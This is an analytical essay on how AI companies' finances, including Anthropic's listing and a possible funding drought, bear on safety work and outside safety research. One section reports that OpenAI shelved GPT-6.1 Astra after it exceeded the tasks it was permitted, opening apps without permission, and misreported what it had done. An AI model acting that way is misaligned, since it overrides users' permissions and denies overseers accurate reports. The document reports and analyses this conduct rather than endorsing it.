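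The company's critics doubt that it would choose well. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its prospectus. He reads its core business plan as getting AI to improve itself, which Anthropic says it must do to avoid losing to its rivals. The company did warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and of a possible political backlash over its views on safety (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

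On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists and other public figures released the MisAnthropic Statement. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) quotes its charge that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Hiscott and Hendrycks both work with the center, which led the campaign. The signatories don't all have the same complaint. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists among them Beff Jezos, a leader of a movement that wants AI to develop faster. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) reports that other critics accuse Anthropic of retreating from its promises on regulation. If the signatories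 are right, Anthropic's strong finances do less for safety than its ratings suggest.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent example of a developer giving up a release for safety. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within the task it had permission to do and whether it truthfully reported what it had done (Kanchwala (2026), *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*).

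The cost of the missing model is hard to separate from that of OpenAI's other problems that autumn, but we can set a rough upper limit. At the end of November, the company's annualised revenue was about $12.5 billion below what it had expected. If that gap grew evenly over two months and the missing model caused all of it, OpenAI lost about $1 billion in sales, which is about as much cash as it uses in a week. The true cost was probably lower, since rivals had cut their prices and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

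OpenAI held back the model even though it was already losing money and was opening talks with investors that same month, so a developer that depends on outside capital can still do this. But the decision was easier because OpenAI had about $100 billion and had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, which gave it a new product to sell. The faults were also bad for business, because companies don't want an AI agent that opens their apps without permission and then misreports what it did. A model that obeyed its users perfectly but could help them build a biological weapon would be harder to hold back, since most customers would never notice the problem.

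Suppose instead that OpenAI were 20 months into a freeze, with $5 billion left and an ageing model. The same delay would cost it a fifth of its cash, and customers might leave before the replacement was ready. Its managers could persuade themselves that bankruptcy would be worse for safety than one flawed release. OpenAI's rules would give them some freedom to go ahead, because its leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group and can adjust its requirements if competitors release riskier models. A safety committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can halt a release, but its members would be under the same financial pressure.

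Less visible cuts would probably come first. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. The team never received anything close to that, according to people who spoke to Fortune, and OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. The company was growing fast at the time. In a freeze, safety researchers and colleagues whose work brought in revenue would compete for fewer chips. If demand fell as well, idle chips could ease that competition.

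Government rules could remove some of these decisions from the companies' control. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Three bills before Congress would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December, and a struggling company would have good reason to lobby for exceptions.

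### Safety research outside the companies

Universities and nonprofits also study how to make AI safe and test the developers' claims. Their largest private funder has been Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz made his fortune from shares in Facebook, now Meta, and outsiders can't see how much of it is still in those shares. He also invested early in Anthropic, and in 2025 he was reported to have moved a stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit. If the nonprofit kept those shares, they were probably worth several billion dollars at the November listing.

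Other donors hold even more of their wealth in AI:

- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and gives tens of millions of dollars a year, much of it for AI safety. He also holds cryptocurrency.
- Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Many employees have pledged shares too, and Anthropic's promise to match their gifts produced the $2.0 billion charge in its third-quarter accounts. Nobody knows how much of this will go to safety research.
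- The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owned about 26% of the company after the 2025 restructuring. It promised $25 billion for health and for protecting society from AI's risks, but nearly all its wealth is in shares that the public can't trade.

A crash would reduce the value of a foundation's AI holdings and its other investments at the same time. A hypothetical foundation with $10 billion might have half of it in Anthropic, a quarter in Meta and a quarter in ordinary investments. If these fell by 70%, 50% and 20% respectively, it would have $4.75 billion left. If it gave away 5% of its assets each year, its annual grants would fall from $500 million to about $240 million.

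Meta's shares fell 64% in 2022. That year, Open Philanthropy cut its planned gifts to one group of global health charities from $500 million to $350 million, and it later raised its standards for grants on long-term risks, including AI. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also collapsed in 2022. Its charitable fund had committed about $160 million, some of it for AI safety. The fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. A donor with varied investments could cut back gradually, but organisations that relied on FTX lost their funding within days.

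A crash in 2027 might do less damage than these examples suggest, because the gains have been so large. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed. After a 70% fall it would be worth $450 billion, still more than in February 2026. Open Philanthropy spent only around $50 million on AI safety in 2023, so even a small part of the founders' remaining wealth could fund several times as much. Organisations that had hired staff expecting gifts at November's share price would be most at risk. The damage would also depend on when the crash came, since founders and employees usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell.

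Some funding would be safer in a crash. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about £66 million a year from the government, and the Future of Life Institute's largest donation came from cryptocurrency. Cheaper chips would also help researchers who rent them. But many of the people who check the developers' work would lose funding just when those developers had the most reason to neglect safety.

### Whether a slowdown would be good for safety

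People who want AI development to pause have a reason to welcome a drought. The Future of Life Institute's panel thinks AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's means of controlling them, and a drought would slow that growth without any government or company having to agree to slow down. Developers would also have less money for lobbying, which might help the bills in Congress.

Anthropic's figures give an idea of how much time this could buy. In a full freeze, its contracts would take its compute spending from about $40 billion a year to $89 billion in the second year, or 2.2 times as much. At its usual fourfold growth a year, that increase takes

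log 2.2 ÷ log 4 = 0.57 years

or about seven months. Two years of freeze would therefore put Anthropic roughly 17 months behind its usual growth in compute. That would be a lot of extra time for safety research, if someone paid for the research.

The delay would be shorter in practice, because better software and chips would let developers do more with the same spending. It would also be uneven, because Alphabet and perhaps DeepSeek could keep adding chips. Developers would lack the checks that an agreed pause would include, so each would know that it was short of money itself but not whether its rivals had stopped. Some would take risks to catch up. Governments might also loosen their rules to rescue a struggling industry.

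Spending could rise very quickly once investors returned, because developers would have idle chips, half-built data centres and two years of untried ideas. A drought would do most for safety if governments used it to replace developers' voluntary promises with binding rules, and if auditors and outside researchers kept their funding throughout.
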